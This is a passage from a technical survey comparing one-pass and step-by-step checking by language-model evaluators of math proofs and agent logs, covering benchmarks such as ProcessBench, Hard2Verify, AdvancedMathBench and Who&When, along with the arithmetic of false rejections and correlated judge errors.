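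This may be because majority voting removes occasional correct detections along with occasional false alarms. If an evaluator detects a certain error in 30% of its attempts, a majority of nine independent attempts will detect it only about 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine will detect it 96% of the time.

The results of Wang, Singh and colleagues fit this. They had three copies of gpt-oss-120B judge each solution separately and then debate until they agreed on a list of defects. The step score rose by 13 points to 82.3, mostly because the joint list contained more of the real errors, and the total cost was 16% of that of a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6. Majority voting with various panels caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps because the members rarely flagged exactly the same ones. Merging all the members' flags gave most of the benefit of the discussion.

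### Where the errors are

Most first errors in ProcessBench come early, clustering in steps 0 to 3 of the two easier sets and steps 1 to 5 of the two harder ones. Solutions in Hard2Verify tend to start well and go wrong after a few steps, so wrong steps are most common in the middle. The two distributions measure different things, because Hard2Verify's counts include every later step that rests on an error. Hard2Verify's counts also fall towards the end because fewer solutions are that long.

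It is less clear whether a late error is harder to find than an early one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test, using an artificial arithmetic task with adjustable calculation depth. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the evaluator, a method that checks each part against what came before scored 99.4 at depth 2, 90.6 at depth 4, 72.3 at depth 6 and 46.6 at depth 8. The drop cannot be attributed to position alone, because deeper calculations have more places where an error could be as well as longer chains of consequences.

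### When the flagged step is not the origin

An evaluator can notice that a solution is wrong but misidentify the step where the error occurred. In version A of the worked example, an evaluator who skims the factoring and then substitutes −3 will see the failure at step 3, one step after the error. In a long solution, the distance can be much greater.

Evaluators can name the wrong location for an error more often than they miss the error entirely. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, an evaluator that saw only the solution up to the current step found the right location in 49.2% of cases, named a wrong one in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When it could also see the later steps, it named a wrong location in 15.7% of cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to detours that look like errors until later steps make use of them. An evaluator that can't see those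 later steps may flag an error too early.

Wang, Yang and colleagues focus on cases where a model flags an error later than the step where it began. Their method, PRO, needs no extra training. It asks a model whether each step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far, and whether it gives a sound basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that step and the next one into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest problem that remains may not be where the error began, so the model proposes up to five possible origins, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and picks the most plausible.

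They prove that adding the second check never delays the first alarm and sometimes makes it earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the combined rule raises an alarm whenever the first check does. But an earlier alarm can be less accurate. If step 4 is sound and step 5 contains the error, step 4 does not support step 5, so the alarm is raised at step 4, one step too soon.

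An ablation on ProcessBench's grade-school problems tested three components: a second check, finer splitting, and a comparison of possible error origins. Qwen2.5-32B located 56% of the errors with none of them, 45% with the first two, and 68% with all three. The comparison evidently accounts for much of the improvement.

The next table compares PRO with GoV, a method that checks only forwards. Each cell gives the localisation rate, then the acceptance rate on correct solutions, both in per cent.

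| Model | Grade-school, GoV | Grade-school, PRO | Medical, GoV | Medical, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 / 95 | 68 / 94 | 28 / 82 | 40 / 71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71 / 97 | 77 / 91 | 29 / 80 | 38 / 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 / 95 | 81 / 95 | 34 / 59 | 42 / 49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69 / 93 | 71 / 93 | 12 / 88 | 27 / 87 |

On the grade-school problems, PRO locates between 0 and 12 more errors out of 207, and the largest gain comes with more false rejections. The results are stronger on the medical problems, where PRO improves localisation with every model. In these problems, a wrong early decision can lead to a series of statements that each sound reasonable. However, three of the four models also reject about 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct solutions when using PRO, and none locates half of the errors. The researchers created the medical errors by corrupting existing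 reasoning, so they may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

### How strict an evaluator is

Evaluators may miss some errors more because they tend to accept steps than because they can't see what is wrong. Zhou and colleagues use the term *strictness* for how readily an evaluator accepts or rejects. An evaluator is *under-critical* when it passes a flawed solution and *over-critical* when it rejects a correct one. Blaming the wrong step for an error is a separate mistake.

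In their examples from Qwen3-8B, the model's checks seem to justify a verdict it had already made. One solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model's check repeated the result without redoing the sum. In other examples, the model was too critical and treated trivial wording issues as reasoning errors.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's verdict on a step is fixed before it writes the paragraph about that step. To test this, they ran the model 16 times on each flawed solution in a set and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They then looked at the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its next words, at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They subtracted the average state before a wrong acceptance from the average state before a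 correct rejection, which gave them a direction that they could add to the hidden state in new cases.

The adjustment made the model stricter. In the bandage problem with the faulty sum above, the adjusted model produced the correct expression, x + 59. On the second-easiest set of ProcessBench, the best setting cut under-critical mistakes by a third, and a similar adjustment towards leniency cut over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. Each adjustment increased the other kind of mistake.

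To avoid that trade-off, their full method, VerifySteer, first uses a small classifier to predict whether the whole solution is correct, then makes the evaluator stricter or more lenient accordingly when it checks the steps. On Hard2Verify, this raised FARE-20B's localisation rate from 28.5% to 37.3% and its acceptance rate from 76.2% to 81.0%. Qwen3-8B's localisation rate rose less, from 18.0% to 21.5%. So a bias towards acceptance explains some of the missed errors, but most of those a small model misses on olympiad problems remain unexplained.

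### Fatal errors in university-level proofs

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, labels errors as fatal or recoverable and does not require evaluators to find the first error. An evaluator that rejects a sound proof over a recoverable error has therefore made a false rejection. One that rejects a bad proof over a recoverable error gets the verdict right but may get no credit for identifying the fault.

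The model gpt-oss-120B checks the stated fault by comparing the evaluator's explanation with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, which is plausible for a model that is given the experts' analysis. The table's first three columns give percentages of proofs, and the last two give balanced F1.

| Evaluator | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right fault | F1, verdict only | F1, right fault |
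|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The best scores are 76.0 for the verdict alone and 65.1 for getting both the verdict and the fault right. Strong models now over-accept too, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed more than 60% of the flawed proofs. When it rejected one, it named the right fault about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. All these figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts varied between attempts.

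GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap. Hard2Verify has stricter rules and might well count some of those omissions as errors, in which case flagging them would be correct on that benchmark.

The model also accepted 112 flawed proofs. Of these, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that evaluators struggle when they need to examine a proof as a whole. The structural errors fit that conclusion, but the reasoning category also includes miscalculations, which a reader can often catch within a single step.

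Kong and colleagues also compared how well eleven models write proofs with how well they check them, using 31 problems of doctoral-exam level. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs for the right reason, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof-writing ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers, including GPT-5.5, also rejected many sound proofs.

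Training can improve both rates. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations. They also included flawed proofs that other models had repaired, so that the model would not learn to reject everything. On 94 proofs held back from training, it scored 79.1 on the verdict alone, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Running the model eight times and accepting only proofs that passed every time raised the detection rate from 77.0% to 85.0%, but lowered acceptance of sound proofs from 81.4% to 79.4%.

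## How verdicts on steps add up to a verdict on the whole

Under the any-flag rule, a step judge rejects a solution if it flags any step. A judge that works well on short solutions can therefore be useless on long ones, because each extra step is another chance to reject a correct solution by mistake.

### The arithmetic of the any-flag rule

Suppose a solution has n steps. The evaluator flags a wrong step with probability d (the per-step detection rate) and a correct step with probability f (the per-step false-rejection rate). Assume for now that the verdicts are independent, so a flag on one step doesn't change the probability of a flag on another.

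- The evaluator accepts a correct solution only if it passes every step, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ.
- It accepts a solution with one wrong step if it misses the error and passes the other n − 1 steps. It therefore rejects that solution with probability 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.
- Its first flag falls on an error at step k if it passes the k − 1 steps before the error and then flags step k, which has probability d(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹.

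Take a judge that catches 70% of wrong steps and flags 3% of correct ones.

| | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 73.7% | 29.6% |
| Solutions with one error rejected | 77.2% | 90.9% |
| Rejected only because of a flag on a sound step | 7.2% | 20.9% |
| Error at step 5 located | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Error at the last step located | 53.2% | 21.3% |

Judges reject longer flawed solutions more often only because those solutions contain more sound steps to flag by mistake. If a flawed solution has n steps, one of them wrong, and the judge flags a wrong step with probability d and a sound step with probability f, the gap between the rejection rates for flawed and correct solutions is (d − f)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹. With d at 70% and f at 3%, the gap shrinks from 51 points at ten steps to 20 at forty. A program that flagged 3% of steps at random would reject 70% of forty-step solutions,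 whether flawed or correct.

To accept 95% of correct solutions, the judge needs a per-step false-rejection rate of about 0.005 (one in 195 correct steps) for ten-step solutions and about 0.0013 (one in 780) for forty-step solutions. A more lenient setting would achieve these rates, but Zhou and colleagues found when they adjusted strictness directly that leniency also lets more errors through.

Process reward models have a milder version of the same problem when they multiply step probabilities into a single score, as the one built by Lightman and colleagues does. Multiplying doesn't require the steps to be independent, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps are right. But forty steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.296, while nine such steps and one at 0.4 give 0.304. A sound forty-step solution would therefore rank below a ten-step solution containing a step that the model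 rates as probably wrong.

### When verdicts depend on one another

In practice, an evaluator's verdicts on steps are rarely independent of one another. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) make this point in *E-valuator* about evaluators that score each action of an AI agent. In mathematics, a judge that misreads the notation in one solution may object to several steps there and then to none in the next solution.

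A judge rejects fewer correct solutions when its false alarms are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose it flags 1% of correct steps in 90% of solutions and 21% in the other 10%, for an average of 3%. It then accepts 82% of correct ten-step solutions, compared with 74% if the rate were 3% in every solution. For forty-step solutions, the figures are 60% and 30%.

Pandit and colleagues report both step rates and any-flag verdicts on Hard2Verify, so independence can be tested there. The predictions below, in per cent, use averages of 9.3 steps per solution and 4.9 wrong steps per flawed solution. For flawed solutions, they count only flags on wrong steps.

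| Evaluator | Correct accepted, predicted | Correct accepted, actual | Flawed rejected, predicted | Flawed rejected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 | 86 | over 99 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 81 | over 99 | 91 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 59 | 88 | 99 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 98 | 94 | 59 |

All four evaluators accept many more correct solutions than they would if their errors on steps were independent. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 61 of the 1,080 correct steps. If those flags had been spread evenly, they would have hit 17 or 18 of the 42 correct solutions, but GPT-5 rejected only six. Clustering of false flags in the same solutions may explain only part of this gap. More than half of the correct steps probably belong to flawed solutions, where an evaluator that places the first error one step too early wrongly flags a correct step without rejecting a correct solution. Correct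 solutions may also be shorter than average.

Missed errors also cluster within solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 44% of wrong steps, and flawed solutions had about five wrong steps each. If its chances of catching each one were independent, it would have rejected about 94% of flawed solutions, but it rejected only 59%. Variation in the number of wrong steps could explain some of the gap, but even if half the solutions had one wrong step and half had nine, the expected rate would still be 72%. A likely cause is that later steps inherit earlier errors. An evaluator that accepts the original mistake has little reason to reject the steps that follow from it, so five wrong steps may offer little more than one chance of detection.

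A flawed solution is more likely to be rejected if it contains several independent errors. With e such errors, the rejection rate is 1 − (1 − d)ᵉ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵉ. For the judge in the worked example, a second error in a ten-step solution raises the rate from 77% to 93%. But later errors don't help an evaluator locate the first one, because that depends only on its verdicts on the first error and the steps before it. This helps explain why evaluators reject many solutions without finding the first error. Judging step by step, GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions, but its first flag fell on the right step in only 68%.

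### Repeating the check

The any-flag rule also applies to repeated checks of a whole solution. Each extra check of a flawed solution is another chance to catch the error, whereas checking an extra sound step can only add a false alarm. If each check independently caught 66% of flawed solutions, sixteen checks would catch practically all of them.

In practice, combining verdicts from repeated checks still misses some flawed solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that, on a lightly corrected version of Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini rejected 66.3% of flawed solutions with one check and 82.9% when any of sixteen checks could reject. About a sixth of the flawed solutions therefore passed all sixteen checks.

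The rate of false rejections varied widely. GPT-5-mini made none on that set. On Putnam competition problems and research-level problems, however, both GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b had false-rejection rates above 10% under the sixteen-check rule.

Using different models doesn't remove the dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.5 independent votes for a panel of ten open-weight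 judges, and finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors. These tasks are not proof checking, so the exact figures may not apply there.

### When correct solutions are rare

On hard problems, most candidate solutions may be wrong, and an expert has to read whatever the evaluator accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, D the whole-solution detection rate and A the acceptance rate on correct solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives the number of solutions an expert must read for each correct one that survives:

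1 + ((1 − p) / p) × ((1 − D) / A)

Under the any-flag rule, with independent verdicts and one error per flawed solution, the last fraction simplifies to (1 − d) / (1 − f), which does not depend on the length n. For the judge in the worked example, the fraction is 0.31. If one candidate in twenty is correct, the expert reads about 6.9 solutions for each correct one, compared with 20 without an evaluator.

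Solution length still affects how many correct solutions the judge rejects. Out of 1,000 candidates with 50 correct ones, the judge would pass about 254 ten-step solutions, 37 of them correct. With forty-step solutions, it would pass about 102, 15 of them correct. About 15% of the solutions the expert reads would be correct in both cases, but with forty-step solutions the expert would never see 35 of the 50 correct ones.

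### What a fair comparison holds equal

More checks mean more chances to flag an error, even in a correct solution. Tyen and colleagues suggested this as the reason accuracy on mistake-free solutions fell as their prompts called for more detailed checking. Finding that step-by-step checking catches more errors than a one-pass reading is therefore little evidence that it is more accurate, unless both methods reject correct solutions at the same rate.

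Balanced F1 does not fully solve the problem, because a lenient evaluator can raise its score just by becoming stricter. Huang and colleagues compared a single check by GPT-5-mini with a method that checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, the second method raised detection from about 68% to 84% and balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.85, but lowered acceptance of correct proofs from 92% to 86%. These figures alone do not show how much of the gain in balanced F1 came from closer reading. The audit of this benchmark's grades also showed that some of the extra rejections were justified.

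A fair test fixes the false-rejection rate for whole solutions, say at 5%, and then compares detection rates. If a one-pass reading detects 60% of flawed solutions at that rate, a step judge with independent verdicts and one error per solution must catch about 58% of the wrong steps to match it. It must also flag only 0.5% of the correct steps in ten-step solutions, or 0.13% in forty-step ones. Step checking does better only if single steps are so much easier to judge that the evaluator can keep false alarms this rare. The limit is looser when false alarms cluster in the same solutions, by an amount that depends on the evaluator.

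Researchers can set the false-rejection rate for whole solutions without assuming that verdicts on steps are independent. Sadhuka and colleagues count a false alarm whenever the evaluator flags any step of a successful run. To apply their basic procedure to written solutions, researchers record the most suspicious step score in each of a set of known correct solutions, then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maximum scores exceeds it. These scores already reflect any clustering of mistaken flags. The solutions used to set the threshold should resemble those in the test, especially in length. If verdicts were independent, a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ten-step solutions would accept only 81% of correct forty-step ones.

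The procedure needs at least 45 correct solutions to guarantee a 5% cap with 90% confidence. With fewer, it sets a threshold that rejects nothing. This happens with Hard2Verify, which has 42.

Comparisons between methods also need to account for computing budget. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, twelve checks of the whole proof reached a balanced F1 of 0.87 but used twelve times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as one check. Dividing the proof reached 0.85 with 2.4 times as many tokens as one check. It therefore looks like much better value than repeated checking, which a comparison with a single check would not show.

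Checking each step in a separate call also makes the evaluator process earlier steps again. If each call includes the solution up to the current step, the evaluator processes 55 steps in total over ten calls and 820 over forty. Huang and colleagues weight GPT-5-mini's input tokens at an eighth of its output tokens, while *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* counts both equally in its budgets. Step checking with many short answers therefore appears to use less compute under the first method.

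### Why global errors break the model

The formulas assume that a flawed solution contains at least one wrong step, which the evaluator flags with probability d. A solution with a global error, such as a missing case, may have no wrong step. If every step is sound, the evaluator flags each one with only the false-rejection probability f, so it rejects the solution with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same as for a correct solution. For the judge in the worked example, that probability is 26% at ten steps and 70% at forty, and every such rejection comes from flagging a sound step.

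If the false-rejection rate is fixed at 5%, the detection rate for these solutions is also 5%. If they make up a fifth of all flawed solutions, even a judge that catches every wrong step detects at most 81% of flawed solutions. Splitting solutions into smaller steps does not raise that limit.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* re-examined the labels in Hard2Verify and reclassified five of the 42 solutions labelled correct as flawed. Four contained a false step. In the fifth, the original annotators had marked every step correct, but the solution left out one direction of the proof, the upper bound, which takes a full page in the official solution.

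Hard2Verify's rules assign such an omission to the last step, but the chance of detecting it there may be far from d. The judge must compare the final claim with the original problem and identify what the preceding steps never established, which is a different task from checking an inference. An additional check of the complete argument would have its own detection rate for global errors, but it would also add another opportunity to reject a correct solution.

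## The same solutions judged in one pass and step by step

Several studies have had one evaluator judge the same solutions both in one pass and step by step. A fair test would fix the false-rejection rate in advance, which none of them did, but some published enough detail to show whether an evaluator that located more errors also rejected more correct solutions.

### Simple puzzles in 2023

Tyen and colleagues compared three ways of asking models for the first mistake in a BIG-Bench Mistake solution:

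- Whole solution: the model reads everything and answers with a step number or "No".
- Yes or no per step: a separate call for each step shows the solution up to that point, and the first step the model calls incorrect is its answer.
- Written check per step: the calls are the same, but the model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

GPT-4 did best of the five models tested. It gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for 39.8% of solutions when judging the whole solution, 52.9% when answering yes or no for each step, and 43.4% when using written checks. About nine in ten of the solutions contain a mistake, so these averages mostly reflect how often GPT-4 located one. The appendix splits the results, and each cell below gives the percentages for the three methods in the same order.

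| Task | Mistake-free solutions accepted | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 88 / 82 / 59 | 28 / 39 / 31 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83 / 83 / 80 | 59 / 63 / 92 |
| Logical deduction | 100 / 100 / 0 | 39 / 67 / 11 |
| Arithmetic | 53 / 47 / 27 | 42 / 42 / 45 |
| Matching brackets | 98 / 79 / 14 | 7 / 41 / 44 |
| Average | 84 / 78 / 36 | 35 / 50 / 44 |

Asking for a yes or no on each step raised the share of mistakes located by 15 points and lowered the share of correct solutions accepted by 6 points. The averages in the last row give a balanced F1 of about 50 for the whole-solution question and 61 for the yes-or-no question. The gain was smallest on arithmetic and shuffled objects, where solutions average about five steps, and largest on matching brackets, where they average 24.5. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but splitting the question plausibly helps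 most when the model would otherwise have to search a long solution.

Written checks were much less successful, with an implied balanced F1 of about 40. The logical deduction task accounts for part of this. Without it, written checks located 53% of mistakes, compared with 46% for yes-or-no answers, but accepted only 45% of correct solutions, compared with 73%.

The extra chances to report a mistake could explain why acceptance fell between the whole-solution question and the yes-or-no question about each step. They cannot explain the much larger drop when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, because both step methods make one call per step. On matching brackets, acceptance fell from 79% to 14% between the two step methods, so GPT-4 must have marked more of the individual steps as wrong when it wrote out its reasoning.

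When GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, read the whole solution, it located none of the mistakes in word sorting, logical deduction or arithmetic, and about 1% in the other two tasks. Asking it about each step raised those figures to between 2% and 25%.

Four of the tasks have few mistake-free solutions, between 6 and 62 each, and the 100% and 0% for logical deduction are based on only six. Tyen and colleagues also allowed only a one-word answer to the whole-solution question and never let a model reason in writing about the complete solution. Their results therefore do not separate the effect of splitting the solution from the effect of using more computation to judge it.

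They also tested whether the verdicts could predict if a solution's final answer was right. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so calling every answer wrong scores 78 on their measure, a weighted average of F1 scores. The verdicts scored below 78 in 40 of the 60 published combinations of model, task and method. GPT-4 averaged 76 when it judged the whole solution at once, 82 when it answered yes or no for each step, and 72 when it wrote out a check of each step.

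This comparison can penalize an evaluator for correctly finding a mistake, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 solutions contain a mistake but only 255 have a wrong answer. An evaluator that found every mistake and raised no false alarms would therefore score at most about 82. GPT-4 scored 85 on that task with the whole-solution question but located only 39% of the mistakes, so predicting whether the answer is right is evidently a different skill from checking the reasoning.

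### Asking for the first error or for a label on every step

Pandit and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Hard2Verify with 23 newer models. Under one prompt, the model gives the number of the first incorrect step. Under the other, it answers yes or no for every step, and the researchers take the first "no" as the located error. In both cases, the model sees the whole solution in a single call and is asked to write out its reasoning. This at least partly avoids the unequal computation of the BIG-Bench Mistake test, but the experiment compares two forms of answer and does not test checking each step in a separate call.

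Labelling every step raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. The score rose by 10.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.9 for GPT-5, and fell by 11.6 for Seed-OSS-36B. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a model inspect it more closely, which helps capable models and can hurt weaker ones.

If closer inspection were the main cause of the gains, the published rates should show that the models that gained located more errors. In the table, the number before each arrow is the rate when the model was asked for the first error, and the number after it is the rate when the model labelled every step.

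| Evaluator | Correct solutions accepted, of 42 | Errors located, of 158 | Change in balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | +5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | +10.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | +12.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36 → 34 | 73 → 82 | +3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 18 → 38 | 16 → 9 | −5.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | −11.6 |

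Gemini's gain came entirely from accepting 12 more correct solutions, since it located two fewer errors. Labelling every step mainly made most models more lenient. Of the 23 models, 19 accepted more correct solutions, but only 10 located more errors and 13 located fewer.

The wording of the prompts may explain this. In the first-error prompt, the task is to identify the first incorrect step, and a correct solution is an exception to be reported as −1. A model could easily take this as a hint that the solution contains an error. The other prompt contains an open question about each step.

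The results for seven models, including GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models, are better evidence of closer inspection because these models did at least as well on both rates and better on at least one. No model did worse on both. GPT-5 accepted three more correct solutions and located eight more errors. This is an improvement regardless of how strict the model was, but it is small and another run might not reproduce it.

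The evidence also only partly supports the claim about capable models. If the models are ranked by how accurately they label steps, the top six all gained and eight of the bottom eleven lost. But the ranking and the gain are calculated from the same step labels, so a model whose labels happened to be poor would tend to both rank low and show a loss.

Balanced F1 also exaggerates the harm to weak models, because it depends mostly on the lower of the two rates. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 20 more correct solutions and located 7 fewer errors. Its balanced F1 fell from 16.4 to 10.7, although the plain average of its two rates rose by 21.6 points. On that average, 19 of the 23 models did better with step labels. Pandit and colleagues advise users to test both prompts on their own evaluator, which seems sensible given how much the trade-off varies.

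### Step-by-step instructions can also make an evaluator stricter

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that instructions to go step by step had the opposite effect. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Each model gave one verdict per proof under each of three prompts: a fairly open request for analysis, a stricter step-by-step evaluation and a scoring rubric.

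The step-by-step prompt made the models reject more correct proofs. At high reasoning effort, it reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the simple average of its rates of detecting flawed proofs and accepting correct ones, by 27.3%. Most models caught almost all flawed proofs under this prompt, but an evaluator that rejects nearly everything would too.

The paper suggests that a model working step by step may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves something that looks wrong locally. That could well happen, but the prompt also demanded more rigour, and the experiment did not test the effects of rigour and step-by-step checking separately. Strict wording alone can have a large effect. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b twelve prompts designed to catch errors, the model missed fewer flawed proofs under the harsher prompts but rejected more correct ones, up to 37.3% of them.

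Strictness also helps explain a result from grading on a scale. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had models score 435 proofs from 0 to 7 and compared their scores with experts' scores. In the one-pass version, a model read the proof with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then scored it. In the two-stage version, it first judged whether the proof was correct and listed the key errors, then used that list to set the score.

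| Model | Typical error, one pass | Typical error, two stages | Average bias, one pass | Average bias, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.27 | 1.38 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini | 1.82 | 1.65 | +0.76 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.74 | 1.71 | +0.73 | +0.53 |

The typical error is the root mean square difference from the experts' scores, in points, and a positive bias means that the model was too generous. Ma and colleagues conclude that staged checking can help weaker models but not stronger ones, the reverse of what Pandit and colleagues found for step labels. The two-stage method lowered the average score of all three models, which may explain Ma and colleagues' result, since lower scores helped the two models that had been too generous and slightly hurt o3, which had not. The differences in typical error are also small compared with the 95% intervals for the one-pass figures, which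 extend about 0.16 to 0.22 points either way.

All these experiments changed the evaluator's strictness along with the size of the unit it judged. GPT-4's written checks and the 2026 step-by-step prompt made models stricter, while the Hard2Verify step labels usually made them more lenient. A single comparison of prompts therefore cannot show whether judging steps is inherently more accurate or less accurate than judging whole solutions.

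### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the term *failure attribution* for finding which of many actions caused a team of AI agents to fail at a task. They define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs on tasks such as looking up information on the web.

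The comparison covers three methods. In the one-pass method, the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice within that half until one step remains.

GPT-4o did poorly with all three. On the shorter logs, which have at most ten steps, when it knew the right answer to the task, it named the exact step in 25.5% of cases reading step by step and 12.5% in one pass. Without the answer, the figures were 15.3% and 13.5%, both worse than the 19.1% expected from guessing. On the longer logs without the answer, it named the exact step in 8.8% of cases reading step by step and 3.5% in one pass. There are only about 58 of those logs, so this is a difference between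 five correct identifications and two.

One-pass reading named the responsible agent correctly 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 26% to 35% for step-by-step reading. On the longer logs, step-by-step reading more often gave an answer within one step of the decisive one (14.7% compared with 12.1%). One-pass reading did better when the margin was two steps, and at five steps it led by 43.1% to 33.6%.

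An evaluator that reads step by step is at a disadvantage here because whether a mistake is decisive depends on what happens later. If an agent opens the wrong web page and then goes back, an evaluator that stops at the wrong page never sees the recovery. Longer logs also give it more chances to stop too early. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as logs grew longer for all three methods, and most sharply for the step-by-step method. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three located almost none of the decisive mistakes.

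Step-by-step reading also used more tokens, about 88,000 per log compared with 17,000 for one pass. A hybrid method picked the agent in one pass and then checked only that agent's steps. It used 149,000 tokens and reached 12.3% accuracy on the longer logs, or about seven correct identifications.

The labels are uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on them in total and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations, which they settled by discussion. Who&When also includes only failed runs, so it cannot measure how often an evaluator would blame a step in a successful run.

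### Newer models and a newer benchmark

In October 2026, Deng, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in *DeFA* with three recent models, using all 184 logs from Who&When and 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Each cell gives the percentage of logs in which the model named the exact step, then the percentage in which it came within one step.

| Benchmark and model | One pass | Step by step | Binary search |
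|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GLM-5.2 | 17.9 / 46.7 | 27.2 / 41.3 | 31.5 / 44.6 |
| Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7 / 46.2 | 22.3 / 41.8 | 34.8 / 46.7 |
| Who&When, Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8 / 46.7 | 23.4 / 41.8 | 37.5 / 49.5 |
| Pro, GLM-5.2 | 69.7 / 80.0 | 69.0 / 77.3 | 64.3 / 74.0 |
| Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3 / 79.3 | 66.0 / 74.7 | 68.3 / 83.7 |
| Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 71.7 / 83.3 | 71.7 / 78.3 | 70.3 / 83.0 |

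On Who&When, step-by-step reading was still more accurate than one-pass reading at identifying the exact step, by about 8 to 9 points. But the one-pass answers were off by exactly one step in about 30% of the logs, and when answers within one step counted as correct, one-pass reading was more accurate for every model.

The model seems to have more trouble numbering steps than detecting errors. In one pass, it has to give the step number itself, whereas in the other two methods the program keeps track of the position. The model may instead detect the error's first consequence and report the step next to the real one. Deng and colleagues did not test either explanation, but if either is correct, the exact-step score overstates how much judging step by step improves the model's understanding.

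On Who&When Pro, one-pass reading matched or slightly beat step-by-step reading at identifying the exact step of the error. The models also scored far higher overall. *CoEvo-RSI*, another 2026 paper, excluded the benchmark's single-agent logs on the grounds that attribution on them was almost saturated.

The two benchmarks contain different kinds of error. Who&When records failures that occurred naturally, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes it as small, with a limited variety of agents and tasks. To build Who&When Pro, the developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the label more certain, but an inserted error may be unusually easy to spot.

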